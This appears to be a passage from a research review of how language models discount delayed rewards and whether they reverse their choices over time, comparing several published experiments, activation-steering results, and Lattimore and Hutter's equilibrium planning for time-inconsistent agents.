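Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this method as part of a wider study of whether language models have coherent preferences. They offered each model a choice between $1,000 immediately and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating the later sum to the model's chance of choosing it, and took the indifference point from that curve. They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic discount function to the resulting weights and measured each function's average distance from the data.

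The hyperbolic function closely fit the data for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, while the exponential function fit poorly. Across several models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded from their main analysis any model whose answers did not produce a consistent discount curve. The trend with scale therefore describes only models that gave orderly answers, and it doesn't show how common such answers are. The offers can also be too small to locate a model's indifference point. The exponential model in the table would reject even the largest offer at 60 months, so a researcher could estimate that point only by extending the S-shaped curve beyond the data.

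### Does a hyperbolic curve mean concern for the future?

Mazeika and colleagues consider the hyperbolic result highly significant. They reason that hyperbolic discounting gives more weight to long-term outcomes, so larger models must place "considerable weight on future value".

How much weight a model gives to the future depends on the steepness of its discount curve as well as its shape. A model whose choices fit a hyperbolic curve perfectly, with a k of 1 per month, would give a reward five years away a weight of 1/61, or less than 2%. An exponential discounter that takes off 1% a month would give the same reward a weight of 55%.

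A weaker claim holds. If a hyperbolic and an exponential curve agree at some delay, the hyperbolic curve gives more weight to all later rewards. In the table, the two models agree at 12 months. The hyperbolic model gives about five times as much weight to a reward at 60 months, but less weight to rewards within the first year. Which model gives more weight to the future overall depends on which delays matter for the decision.

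The trend with scale has the same problem. A better hyperbolic fit means the points lie closer to some hyperbolic curve, and that curve could be steeper or shallower than a smaller model's. To show that larger models give more weight to the future, one would have to compare the weights at each delay.

The choices may also reflect an interest rate rather than impatience, as Miller and Yampolskiy's point about borrowing implies. At 5% a year, $1,000 now is worth about $1,276 in five years. A model that answered every question as a financial adviser would produce an exponential curve, but the curve would not show how the model weighed other future outcomes, such as a safer climate or the completion of a long project. GPT-4o's hyperbolic curve suggests that it was not applying a single interest rate, but the curve covers only hypothetical sums of money over five years. Extending it to the decades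 or centuries that matter for some fears about AI would be guesswork.

### Steeper discounting than in people

Two earlier studies measured more directly how steeply models discount later rewards. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) adapted an experiment that Howard Rachlin and colleagues ran on people in 1991. It kept the later reward at $1,000, delayed it by between one month and 50 years, and varied the immediate sum from nothing to $1,000. For each delay, the immediate sum that a model chose half the time showed how much it discounted the later $1,000. The study sampled each model 100 times on each of 217 versions of the question.

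Before fitting a curve, Ross and colleagues checked whether each model preferred some money to none and valued a reward less the longer it was delayed. Only three of the nine models passed, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. All three discounted more steeply than the people in the original experiment.

Ross and colleagues describe the models' discounting as much more irrational than rational, though they grant that there is no agreed rational rate. Steep discounting isn't inconsistent on its own, as the agent with δ = 0.1 in the first section showed. Ross and colleagues measured steepness by fitting only a hyperbolic function, so their results can't show whether an exponential one would have fitted better. Mazeika and colleagues did test the shape of the discount function, and they drew a conclusion about how much weight the models give the future.

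Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, wanted to know whether companies could use language models in place of survey participants. They offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens of an invented currency in one month and more tokens later. The extra wait ranged from one month to three years, and the interest rate from 5% to 200% a year.

GPT-3.5 had no measurable discount curve, because its probability of choosing the later reward depended on the length of the delay but not on the interest rate. When the later reward came three years after the earlier one, the model was no more likely to choose it at 27,000 tokens than at 1,157. It did respond to the amounts when both rewards had the same date. Goli and Singh conclude that it compared the dates first and the amounts only if the dates were equal.

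GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, but it chose the later reward only 16% of the time. When Goli and Singh replaced the tokens with US dollars, in English, they estimated GPT-4's discount rate at about 119% a year. At that rate, $100 now is equivalent to $219 in a year. In comparable studies they cite, people's rates were between 4% and 30%. For Danish kroner, in Danish, GPT-4's rate was about 129%, compared with 25% to 28% for people in Denmark.

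Goli and Singh asked the same questions in 22 languages to test a theory that people are more patient if their language doesn't require a separate future tense. In German, for example, one can say "I go to the cinema tomorrow". GPT-4 chose the later reward 29% of the time in Malay and about 5% of the time in Russian. Goli and Singh estimated its discount rate at 172% to 195% a year for the pooled languages that don't require a future tense, and at 195% to 221% for those that do, such as English and Spanish.

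That fits the theory, but the ranking of individual languages changed considerably between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and changed again when Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 to explain its reasoning. GPT had also translated the questions from English, so the translations could account for some of the variation. A person's discount rate can differ between languages too, but a gap as large as the one between Malay and Russian makes it hard to assign GPT-4 a single discount rate.

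Goli and Singh's experiment can't detect a bias towards immediate rewards. They put the sooner reward a month away to keep such a bias out of their estimates, and they assumed a single yearly discount rate. A quasi-hyperbolic agent would look the same as an exponential one here, because its extra penalty for delay would apply equally to both rewards. The initial month's wait should make a hyperbolic discounter more willing to choose the later reward than if the sooner one were immediate. GPT-4 still looked much more impatient than people.

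### Answers that follow no curve

A discount curve is a useful summary only if the model's choices respond sensibly to time and money. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that many models' choices do not.

Tak and colleagues offered models a choice between two small sums, such as $11 today or $25 in seven days. The later sum was never more than $85, and the longest delay was 180 days. In most questions the sooner sum was available the same day, and in some it was two or four weeks away. They then fitted the chance that a model chose the later sum as a function of the premium, which is the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the sooner one, and the delay between the two sums.

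An orderly chooser is more likely to wait when the premium is higher and less likely when the delay is longer, so the premium at which it is indifferent should rise with the delay. For a hyperbolic discounter choosing between money today and money later, plotting this premium against the delay gives a straight line. A reward t days away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt), so the later sum must be 1 + kt times the sooner one to be equally attractive, which is a premium of kt. With k = 0.01 per day, the premium is 28% for a four-week wait and 56% for an eight-week wait. For an exponential discounter, the line curves upwards.

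Most models did not show the expected pattern. For Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B, the line sloped downwards, meaning the model required less compensation for a longer wait. The larger Qwen3-8B had the clearest orderly pattern, though it discounted only weakly over short delays. Tak and colleagues also tested versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3.

Their function allows only a straight indifference line, so it can't distinguish hyperbolic from exponential discounting. It also includes only the gap between the two dates, not the delay before the sooner one. These simplifications could make the results less clear for a model with an unusual discount curve, but no ordinary kind of discounting would make a longer wait require a smaller premium.

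This doesn't contradict the close fit for GPT-4o. Mazeika and colleagues set aside unstable models and Ross and colleagues set aside six of their nine, while Tak and colleagues reported the disorderly models along with the orderly one. The models in *Sparks of Rationality* were also fairly small, the largest having 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Together, the studies suggest that only some language models discount in an orderly way, so they don't support a general claim that language models discount as people do.

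### Why the measurements disagree

One possible reason is that the researchers tested models of different ages. Goli and Singh used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023, while Tak and colleagues used newer models such as Qwen3.

But the age of the model can't explain everything, because studies disagree even about GPT-4. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave 35 language models seven psychology experiments, including one on discounting. A typical question offered $500 now or $550 in 12 months, and the model's answer determined the next offer. Some questions involved larger sums, and others involved payments instead of gains. GPT-4's score was close to the human average. PaLM 2 (an older Google model) and the basic version of LLaMA-2-70 looked short-sighted, while Claude and an earlier OpenAI model looked far-sighted.

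| Study | Sooner reward | Later reward | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh | 1,000 tokens in a month | 1,004 to 27,000 tokens in 2 to 37 months | GPT-4 far more impatient than people |
| Ross and colleagues | Up to $1,000 now | $1,000 in 1 month to 50 years | GPT-4 more impatient than people |
| Coda-Forno and colleagues | $500 now, for example | $550 in 12 months, for example | GPT-4 close to people |
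| Mazeika and colleagues | $1,000 now | $500 to $30,000 in 1 to 60 months | GPT-4o's curve hyperbolic |
| Tak and colleagues | $6 to $80, today or within four weeks | $7 to $85 within six months | Most models disorderly, Qwen3-8B orderly |

The three studies of GPT-4 may have used different releases, but they also asked different questions and compared the answers with different groups of people. If the assumed discount curve is not exactly right, the estimate of k depends on the range of delays. In Thaler's study, for example, people's answers implied a much higher k for a month's delay than for ten years. Studies with delays of up to six months and up to 50 years could therefore report very different values for the same model. The size of the sums also affects the estimate, at least for people, who tend to discount small sums more steeply than large ones.

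Models also choose differently when they write out their reasoning before answering. When Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 to think step by step, it chose the later option 34.5% of the time, up from 16%, and its choices became more sensitive to the interest rate. For languages without a compulsory future tense, the estimated discount rate fell to between 121% and 137% a year, still higher than in the human studies. In Tak and colleagues' experiments, reasoning changed the premium that Qwen3-8B required at each delay. It also made the models' choices generally more rational, but several models still didn't respond to delay in an orderly way with reasoning switched on.

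Goli and Singh sorted GPT-4's written reasoning by topic. As the delay grew, risk and uncertainty came up more often and investment opportunities less often. If the model is allowing for the chance that the payment never arrives, part of its apparent impatience is a belief about the world, as with Halevy's students, who may have doubted that the experimenter would return. However, a model's written reasons may not be what caused its choice, and writing them may introduce a concern that would not have affected a one-word answer.

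The wording of a question can change how a model interprets the task. Tak and colleagues print Qwen3-4B's reasoning about a choice between $20 and $30. The reasoning alternates between picking the larger sum and answering "Indifferent" on the grounds that an AI can't receive money. It ends on "Indifferent", but the model's final answer is $30. If the options also differed in date, a similar confusion could look like a time preference. Goli and Singh tried to avoid refusals by adding a line to the conversation in which the model had already agreed to take part in the survey, so their results describe a model playing a survey participant.

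Experiments on other economic preferences show how much such details can matter. Ross and colleagues found that playing a teenager or a senior citizen changed GPT-4's attitude to gains and losses differently from advising one. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated the risk attitudes of twelve models from the scores the models assign to possible answers. All twelve were risk-averse, but the inferred preferences were not stable across prompts. If time preferences are also unstable, a single value of k describes a model only for a particular way of asking. According to *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), measuring a model's time preferences includes checking whether a fitted discount function is stable across contexts.

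### Which stage of training could produce a human-like curve?

Developers first train a language model to predict a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. They then tune it to follow instructions and hold conversations, often using people's comparisons of answers. A human-like discount curve could come from either stage, and the difference matters for Miller and Yampolskiy's third origin. The model may have copied how people in its training text choose, or the comparisons may have given it the raters' own preferences or their views about good answers.

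The discount factor used in training is an unlikely source of a language model's time preferences, because it applies within a single reply. Developers also usually set it to 1, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

The text of the first stage contains many records of human choices, but it also contains economics textbooks and articles about hyperbolic discounting. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an answer that shows how the two can mix. The respondent, apparently a language model, chose between a declining sum in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. It switched to the later reward when the sooner one fell from 17 cents to 16, and explained that this reflected a common human pattern, "often exhibiting hyperbolic discounting". But one switching point fits any discount curve, so the choice gives no evidence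 for the explanation, which repeats what people write about intertemporal choice.

Blending writers with different levels of patience could also make a model's discounting hyperbolic, since an average of exponential curves is steeper at first and flatter later, but this depends on how the model blends them. Suppose a third of writers have a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a third have 0.7 and a third have 0.5. If each of the model's answers copies one writer at random, the model waits in half of its answers when the later reward makes the middle group indifferent. Against a reward of 1 now, that later reward is 1.43 after one year and 5.95 after five, exactly as for an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.7. If the model instead averaged the writers' discount weights before choosing, it would be indifferent at 1.43 after one year and at only 3.80 after five, and its curve would no longer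 be exponential. A mixture of consistent writers can therefore explain GPT-4o's curve only if the model combines their values in some way, or if their choices contain the right kind of noise.

Mazeika and colleagues offer a more general reason to suspect the first stage. Among the models they tested, larger ones had preferences more similar to each other's, even across model families. They suggest this is because developers train on overlapping collections of text. The hypothesis concerns preferences in general, and they did not test it on discounting.

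The most direct evidence on the second stage comes from comparing a base model with its tuned version. Across the ten behavioural measures in *CogBench*, models trained with human feedback were on average about 12% closer to people than models trained without it. On discounting, however, LLaMA-2-70 looked short-sighted as a base model, while its chat version looked far-sighted. The tuning didn't simply replace the base model's time preferences with average human ones.

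That comparison is weak evidence. Coda-Forno and colleagues ran the discounting task once per model, with randomness switched off, so nobody knows how much the scores depend on the wording. The score, which runs from 0 for always waiting to 19 for always taking the sooner option, combines general impatience with several known anomalies in human choice and doesn't give a discount curve. The developers of LLaMA-2's chat version also tuned it on conversations, so it differs from the base model in more than human feedback. A base model may simply be worse at responding to the prompt as a question, in which case tuning would change its score without changing any preference.

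Studies of risk show that tuning can greatly change a model's stated economic preferences. In *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024), researchers asked a Mistral model 180 times whether it was risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving. The base model declined to answer 29 times and called itself risk-loving in 81% of the remaining answers. A version tuned to be harmless chose "risk-neutral" every time, and a version tuned to be helpful did so in all but one answer. The label a model gives itself may not match how it chooses between actual gambles, but Buchanan and Foster also found that fine-tuning could give a model a chosen attitude to risk. If tuning can do the same for patience, a developer could remove a human-like discount curve or add one, whatever the base model had learned.

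No known study isolates preference data as the cause of a model's discount curve. To do that, researchers would need to give several copies of one base model the same instruction tuning. They could then train one copy on comparisons from patient raters, a second on impatient raters' comparisons of the same pairs of answers, and a third on comparisons unrelated to delay. If the first two copies' curves moved apart while the third's did not change, the raters' preferences would be the likely cause. If all three curves changed in the same way, the cause would more likely be something the training runs shared, such as practice at answering questions in the expected form.

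## Do language models reverse their choices as time passes?

The discount curves in the previous section came from questions that each model answered from a single point in time. To test for a preference reversal, a researcher can offer the same two dated rewards twice, first when both are far off and again when the sooner one is close, or follow one agent through a task to see whether it abandons its plan. Researchers have tested language models in both ways. Many models lean towards the sooner reward when it is close, but some models' answers vary so much that it is hard to tell what they originally preferred.

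### What a fair test needs

Nothing happens to a language model between two conversations, so the researcher has to describe the passage of time in words. The researcher can write one prompt in which today is Monday and the model chooses between a reward of 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, then repeat the offer in another prompt in which today is Tuesday. Or the researcher can leave out the dates and change the delays, first offering 16 today or 30 tomorrow, then 16 in a month or 30 in a month and a day.

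With people, changing the delays tests only stationarity, because a person may not apply the same rule at every date. If its developer leaves it unchanged, a language model has the same chance of giving each answer to the same prompt on any day, so time invariance holds automatically. By Halevy's result, a model that fails the stationarity test is therefore also time-inconsistent. An assistant that keeps a record of Monday's plan in its prompt is an exception, because its prompt is different on Tuesday and the record may lead it to stick to the plan.

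A model can also switch by chance, but it will do so equally often in both directions if the distance to the rewards doesn't affect its answers. If it chooses to wait 70% of the time when both rewards are distant and 30% of the time when the sooner one is close, it will switch towards the sooner reward in 49% of pairs and away from it in 9%. The evidence of a reversal is the difference between those two percentages, not the total number of switches.

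### Moving both rewards further away

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models from eight developers for 30 human cognitive biases. For each bias, they prepared 1,000 pairs of questions set in 200 management situations, with GPT-4o filling in the details. In the test for hyperbolic discounting, the model first chooses between a smaller reward now and a larger one after a delay. It then chooses between the same two rewards with a much longer wait added to both. It can reason freely before answering on a seven-point scale.

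Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model favours the smaller reward more in the first question than in the second, as a hyperbolic discounter would. The average was 0.24, which made hyperbolic discounting the tenth strongest of the 30 biases. No model had a negative score, and a simulated model that answered at random scored zero.

The models differed widely. Phi-3.5, a small model from Microsoft, scored 0.80, and the next highest was Qwen2.5 72B with 0.42. GPT-4o scored 0.22 and GPT-4o mini 0.03. Larger models did not reliably score higher or lower than smaller ones. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.41 and the 8-billion version 0.11, but the larger version of Google's Gemma 2 scored 0.18 and the smaller 0.35. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 0.00, but it also failed to choose any option in a third of the tests across all biases, so its score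 is poor evidence of consistency.

A model can get a positive score without changing its choice. The score is usually the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. If 7 means a strong preference for the sooner reward and 1 a strong preference for the later one, a model that moves from 5 to 3 changes its choice and scores 0.40, while a model that moves from 3 to 1 prefers to wait both times but scores 0.67. The highest possible score is 6/7, or 0.86, so Phi-3.5 could average 0.80 only by switching its choice in roughly half of the tests or more. The other models' scores don't show how often they switched.

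The cause of the shift is also uncertain. The model may be allowing for the risk that a promised payment falls through. Sozou's agent lowers its estimate of that risk as time passes safely, but a model that sees the offer as new has no such history. It therefore allows for the full risk again and takes the sooner reward. Stating in the prompt that the payer is reliable might be enough to stop the reversal.

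### Twenty minutes with a marshmallow

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat at any time or get two by waiting. At each of 20 steps, which the prompt describes as minutes, the model chooses to wait or eat the marshmallow. Eating ends the run with a reward of 1, while waiting until the end earns 2.

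The researchers collected 84,540 runs from eight model families. They varied the age of the character that the agent played, how much the character craved marshmallows, whether the agent could see what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before answering. Agents claimed the single marshmallow early in 17.6% of runs. They took it at the first step in 6.2% of runs, and in the other 11.4% they waited and then gave in.

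How long they waited is less clear. Bogdanov and colleagues put the median claim at about 17 minutes, but this doesn't fit the average wait of 16.5 steps they report across all runs. The agents that never claimed account for at least 15.7 of those steps, and the remaining 0.8 at most is too little for so many late claims.

Discounting alone can't explain why an agent waits and then gives in, even though this looks like hyperbolic discounting. The single marshmallow is available immediately at every step, while the two marshmallows get closer every minute. With n minutes to go, the agent compares 1 with 2·w(n), where w(n) is the weight of a reward n minutes away. A reward's weight rises as its delay shrinks, so if 2·w(20) is greater than 1, so are 2·w(19), 2·w(18) and all the rest. An agent that prefers to wait at the start therefore has even more reason to wait later. Planning to eat the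 single marshmallow halfway through makes no sense either, since it would be worth more now.

This holds for exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting alike, so impatience can explain only the claims at the first step. In one run that Bogdanov and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4o-mini waited for 17 minutes and then ate the marshmallow. A hyperbolic discounter would wait at the start only if k were at most 0.05 per minute, but would give up with three minutes left only if k were above 0.33. For discounting to explain both choices, the agent's discount function would have to change during the run, as it does for the agent in an earlier section whose discount factor falls with age. That would be time-inconsistency, but there are simpler explanations.

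The odds that an agent would claim at any given step depended on the character it was playing. Compared with an agent playing an adult, the odds were 8.65 times as high for one playing a child and 5.6 times as high for one playing a senior. An agent whose prompt mentioned a craving for marshmallows had about four times the odds of one whose prompt didn't mention its appetite. When the researchers removed these personas, nearly every agent waited to the end.

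A persona stays the same throughout a run, so it can explain why an agent stops waiting and claims at one minute rather than another only when combined with a little randomness. An agent with a 0.2% chance of claiming at each of the last 19 steps would claim at one of them in 3.7% of runs. If a persona multiplied the odds at each step by 8.65, the agent would do so in 28% of runs. Across the whole experiment, a constant chance of about 0.7% per step would produce as many claims after the first step as Bogdanov and colleagues observed.

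Constant randomness fits some models better than others. The risk of claiming stayed low and fairly flat for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, it rose again in the last six minutes, when the two marshmallows were closest. If these models were discounting with some noise, they should have made fewer mistakes as the larger reward approached.

The late rise may come from stories in the training text. People often describe holding out for a long time and then giving in, and a model could be continuing such a story. The reasons agents gave for claiming changed in a similar way. The share of explanations that mentioned craving or impulse fell from 43% in the first few minutes to 16% in the last few, when 20% mentioned tiredness, boredom or the effort of waiting. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models most likely reproduced how people talk about self-control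 and did not actually tire. They leave open how much of the change came from the task itself, since an agent has little reason to mention a long wait in the first minute.

Misunderstandings of the rules or the state of the task seem to have played a small part, appearing in only 1.6% of the explanations. Doubt about whether the second marshmallow would arrive is harder to rule out, because the researchers counted explanations about probabilities as weighing costs and benefits, a category that made up 34% of the total. If that doubt grew, even a consistent agent could wait and then claim. But the prompt promised the second marshmallow and reported the minutes correctly, so the agents had little reason to become more doubtful.

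A small change would turn the task into a test for preference reversals. The researcher would prevent the agent from eating anything before minute 10 and ask it at the start what it planned to do then. At the start, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 would assign a value of 1/3 to one marshmallow at minute 10 and 2/5 to two marshmallows at minute 20, so it would plan to wait. At minute 10, the values would be 1 and 2/3, so it would eat the single marshmallow.

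### Two discount rates for one model

Such a test is informative only if the model already has a reasonably stable preference. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured the same models' patience in two ways and got very different results.

They first used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a sum of money today and a larger sum later. The table compares the models with people from an earlier study of heroin users.

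| Who answered | Estimated k per day | Consistency of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% |
| People in the control group | 0.013 | 96% |
| People who used heroin | 0.025 | 94% |

At these rates, a typical person in the control group would need about $136 in 117 days to give up $54 today. Qwen3-4B would need $70, and the other models $64. The models therefore looked much more patient than people, whereas GPT-4 had looked less patient than people in the studies by Goli and Singh and by Ross and colleagues.

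The researchers then kept the sooner sum and the delay from each question and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the sooner one, to find the amount at which the model's choice changed. They did this with and without asking the model to write out its reasoning.

| Model | Questions with a flip | Mean k | Median k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26 of 27 | 0.076 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 10 of 27 | 0.043 | 0.037 |
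| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 27 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 12 of 27 | 0.086 | 0.046 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B now had a mean k of 0.076, about 30 times the questionnaire's estimate. Even the median was seven times as high.

With reasoning, the smaller model's choice flipped on far fewer questions, while the larger model's flipped on more. The smaller model flipped less because it kept taking the money today however large the later sum became. In one case it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week, which would require a k above 2.7. When the later sum was only $85, its response mentioned possible inflation over the week. The mean k includes only questions with a flip, so it leaves out these refusals and makes the smaller model look more patient with reasoning than without. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the larger model's reasoning as more nuanced.

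The contrast was sharper when the models played a heroin user. With reasoning, the smaller model reversed its choice on only three questions. The larger model chose the later reward on 22 of the 27 original questions and wrote about self-control and recovery. It even preferred to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately, which no discount function would justify.

Even when a choice flips, the flip may not mark a real point of indifference. In the same role, Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but switched to the later payment when it was $925. Its two responses contained almost the same argument for taking the money today. The search converts this switch into a k of 0.117, but the extra dollar is very unlikely to have caused it.

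### An investment that pays too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models account for deadlines. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts gave a deadline for the investment to pay off. If the deadline is one, two or five years away, only the smaller investment can pay off in time, so a model that understands the question should choose it. Each model answered 960 versions of the question, which varied the deadline, the larger sum, the setting, the labels and the order of the options.

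The table gives results for deadlines of one, two and five years, in that order.

| Model | Chose the ten-year investment | Gave the same answer with the options swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47%, 50%, 53% | 6%, 0%, 6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55%, 82%, 92% | 23%, 65%, 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0%, 1%, 3% | 100%, 98%, 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B that answers without a separate reasoning stage, almost always chose whichever option came first, which is why it looks undecided in the first column. The original Qwen3-4B did respond to the deadline, but in the wrong way, choosing the ten-year investment more often as the deadline moved from one year to five.

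Researchers could easily mistake order effects like these for preference reversals. Suppose the later reward is listed first in the distant question and second in the near one. A model that always picks the first option would then choose the later reward in the distant question and the sooner reward in the near one, which looks like a reversal. If the order stayed the same, that model would show no reversal, but neither result would be evidence of how it weighs time.

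The larger commercial models did much better. The Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose the investment that could pay out before the deadline in 95% to 100% of cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect the Claude models apply a rule of choosing the smaller sum whenever the deadline is under ten years. But the larger sum arrives after exactly ten years, so a model that reasoned correctly would switch at the same point. Moving the larger payment to year seven would show which explanation is right.

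A model can understand a deadline and still lack a stable preference when the prompt doesn't include one. With no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year investment 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% of the time when it was listed first. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 100% and 23%. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it at least 92% of the time in either order, and GPT-5.4 at least 83%. GPT-5.4's choices also depended strongly on the amount. It chose the ten-year investment 62.5% of the time at $100,000, a return of about 18% a year over the smaller investment, and every time at $300,000. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 come closest to having a preference that could be tested for reversals.

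### Prompts and activations that change the answer

Some models become more or less patient when prompted to. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki and colleagues gave 12 models the list of choices from the previous section, in which the sooner reward shrinks with each question. Each model had to name the first question at which it would switch to the later reward. The researchers compared its answers when instructed to be future-oriented with its answers when instructed to be present-oriented.

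The discount factors implied by the two sets of answers could differ by at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close to that maximum. Some models responded in the wrong direction, including GPT-4o, which discounted more steeply when the prompt told it to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave scattered answers to the same question. A model that always gives the same number may simply have a habit of giving it.

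The two responsive models' choices also changed with the role or situation in the prompt. They favoured later rewards in the role of a finance minister and sooner ones during a national disaster. This isn't inconsistent discounting, because the situation changed as well as the answer. But a researcher who describes the near offer in more urgent language could accidentally create an apparent reversal.

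Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the answers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 by intervening inside the model, looking for the parts that affect its choice between the short and the long term. In one method, they copied activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) from a run with one prompt into a run with another and checked whether the choice changed. Several methods pointed to the second half of the model, particularly one component in layer 24.

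In that region, the activations for different time horizons lay roughly in order, from seconds to centuries. They separated into two groups, one for each choice, where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. The model therefore represents time internally in a more graded way than its answers to the deadline questions suggest.

The researchers then added a pattern of activations associated with long-term answers to one layer of the model as it ran. In the most effective setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, enough to raise an even chance to 77%. Subtracting the pattern made short-term answers more likely. Stronger interventions made the text worse, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the evidence for this kind of control suggestive.

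They did not test whether the intervention affects near and distant choices equally. If it does, it could hide a reversal without removing its cause. Suppose a model waits 60% of the time when both rewards are distant and 40% of the time when the sooner one is available immediately. Multiplying the odds of waiting by 3.4 raises these figures to about 84% and 69%. The model now usually waits in both cases, but it still becomes less willing to wait as the sooner reward approaches, and a more tempting sooner reward could bring the reversal back.

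### Inconsistent preferences or unstable answers?

A model with a stable but inconsistent preference would switch mainly in one direction and for the sums that its discount curve predicts. Rewording the question or swapping the options would make little difference. Malberg and colleagues provide evidence of the direction, since none of their 20 models leaned the other way on average, a pattern that random answers would not produce. For Phi-3.5, the shift was large enough to count as frequent reversal, at least in that one format.

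Unstable answers explain the small Qwen models' choices better than discounting does. Their apparent patience depends on how it is measured, and one of them chooses mainly by the order of the options. The claims after a wait in the marshmallow task also look more like role-playing and chance than discounting, although the late rise in two of the models remains partly unexplained.

The best candidates for a proper test are models that gave steady answers in the investment experiment, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Malberg and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues did not offer the newer models the same dated rewards both well in advance and shortly before they were due. A researcher could do so by changing only the date in the prompt and asking each question many times in both orders. Half of the prompts for the later date could include the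 model's earlier plan. If the model reversed its choice only when the prompt omitted the plan, the reversal would be real, but a note of the plan would be enough to prevent it.

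## Would an inconsistent agent make itself consistent?

An agent that can foresee its own changes of mind may want to plan around its later selves, as the sophisticated agent does, or give up resources to restrict their choices. A machine might also be able to rewrite its own preferences, which people mostly can't, and Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an inconsistent AGI could do this to make itself consistent.

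### Planning around later selves

Lattimore and Hutter give an example with three steps. At step 1, the agent weights the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it weights the rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1, so it has become more short-sighted. The agent can stop at step 1 or go on. If it goes on, it chooses at step 2 between a reward of 3 and a smaller reward followed by a reward of 3 at step 3.

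| What the agent does | Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Goes on, then takes the 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Goes on, then waits | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

At step 1, the best plan is to go on and then wait, which is worth 9. But at step 2 the agent would take the 3, an outcome worth only 5 by the weights of step 1. A naive agent goes on, expecting to wait, and gets that outcome. A sophisticated agent foresees that it won't wait, so it compares stopping, worth 8, with going on, worth 5, and stops.

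This reasoning treats the agent as a series of players in a game, one for each step. Each player chooses a single action and judges the outcome by its own discount weights. The agent works out what the last player will do, then what the player before it will do given that, and so on back to the present. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy in which no player could do better in any situation by changing only its own action.

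If the game has a last step, working backwards always produces an equilibrium policy. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one also exists for an agent that might run forever, if it has a finite number of actions and observations, its rewards are bounded, and the rewards still to come eventually count for almost nothing. Their proof cuts the game off at later and later steps and solves each shortened game backwards. Some of these solutions converge to a policy that is an equilibrium of the endless game.

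An agent that uses equilibrium planning can make a pair of choices that no consistent agent would make, whatever its discount function. Suppose the tempting reward at step 2 is 1 instead of 3. The later self would then wait, so the agent goes on at step 1 and gets the outcome worth 9. When the tempting reward is 3, the agent stops at step 1, although the outcome it prefers is still available. A consistent agent that preferred the rewards 1, 1, 3 to the 4 would choose them in both cases. Lattimore and Hutter use a version of this example to prove that equilibrium planning is not ordinary reward maximization with a different set of weights.

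A game can also have several equilibria. Take the earlier agent that looks only two steps ahead and can stop at step t for a reward of t/(t + 1). If it is naive, it never stops. Lattimore and Hutter show that it has exactly two equilibrium policies, one that stops at any odd step and one that stops at any even step. Under the even policy, the agent at step 2 knows that it won't stop at step 3, and step 4 is beyond its horizon, so it stops and gets 2/3. Under the odd policy, it stops at step 1 for the same reason and gets 1/2.

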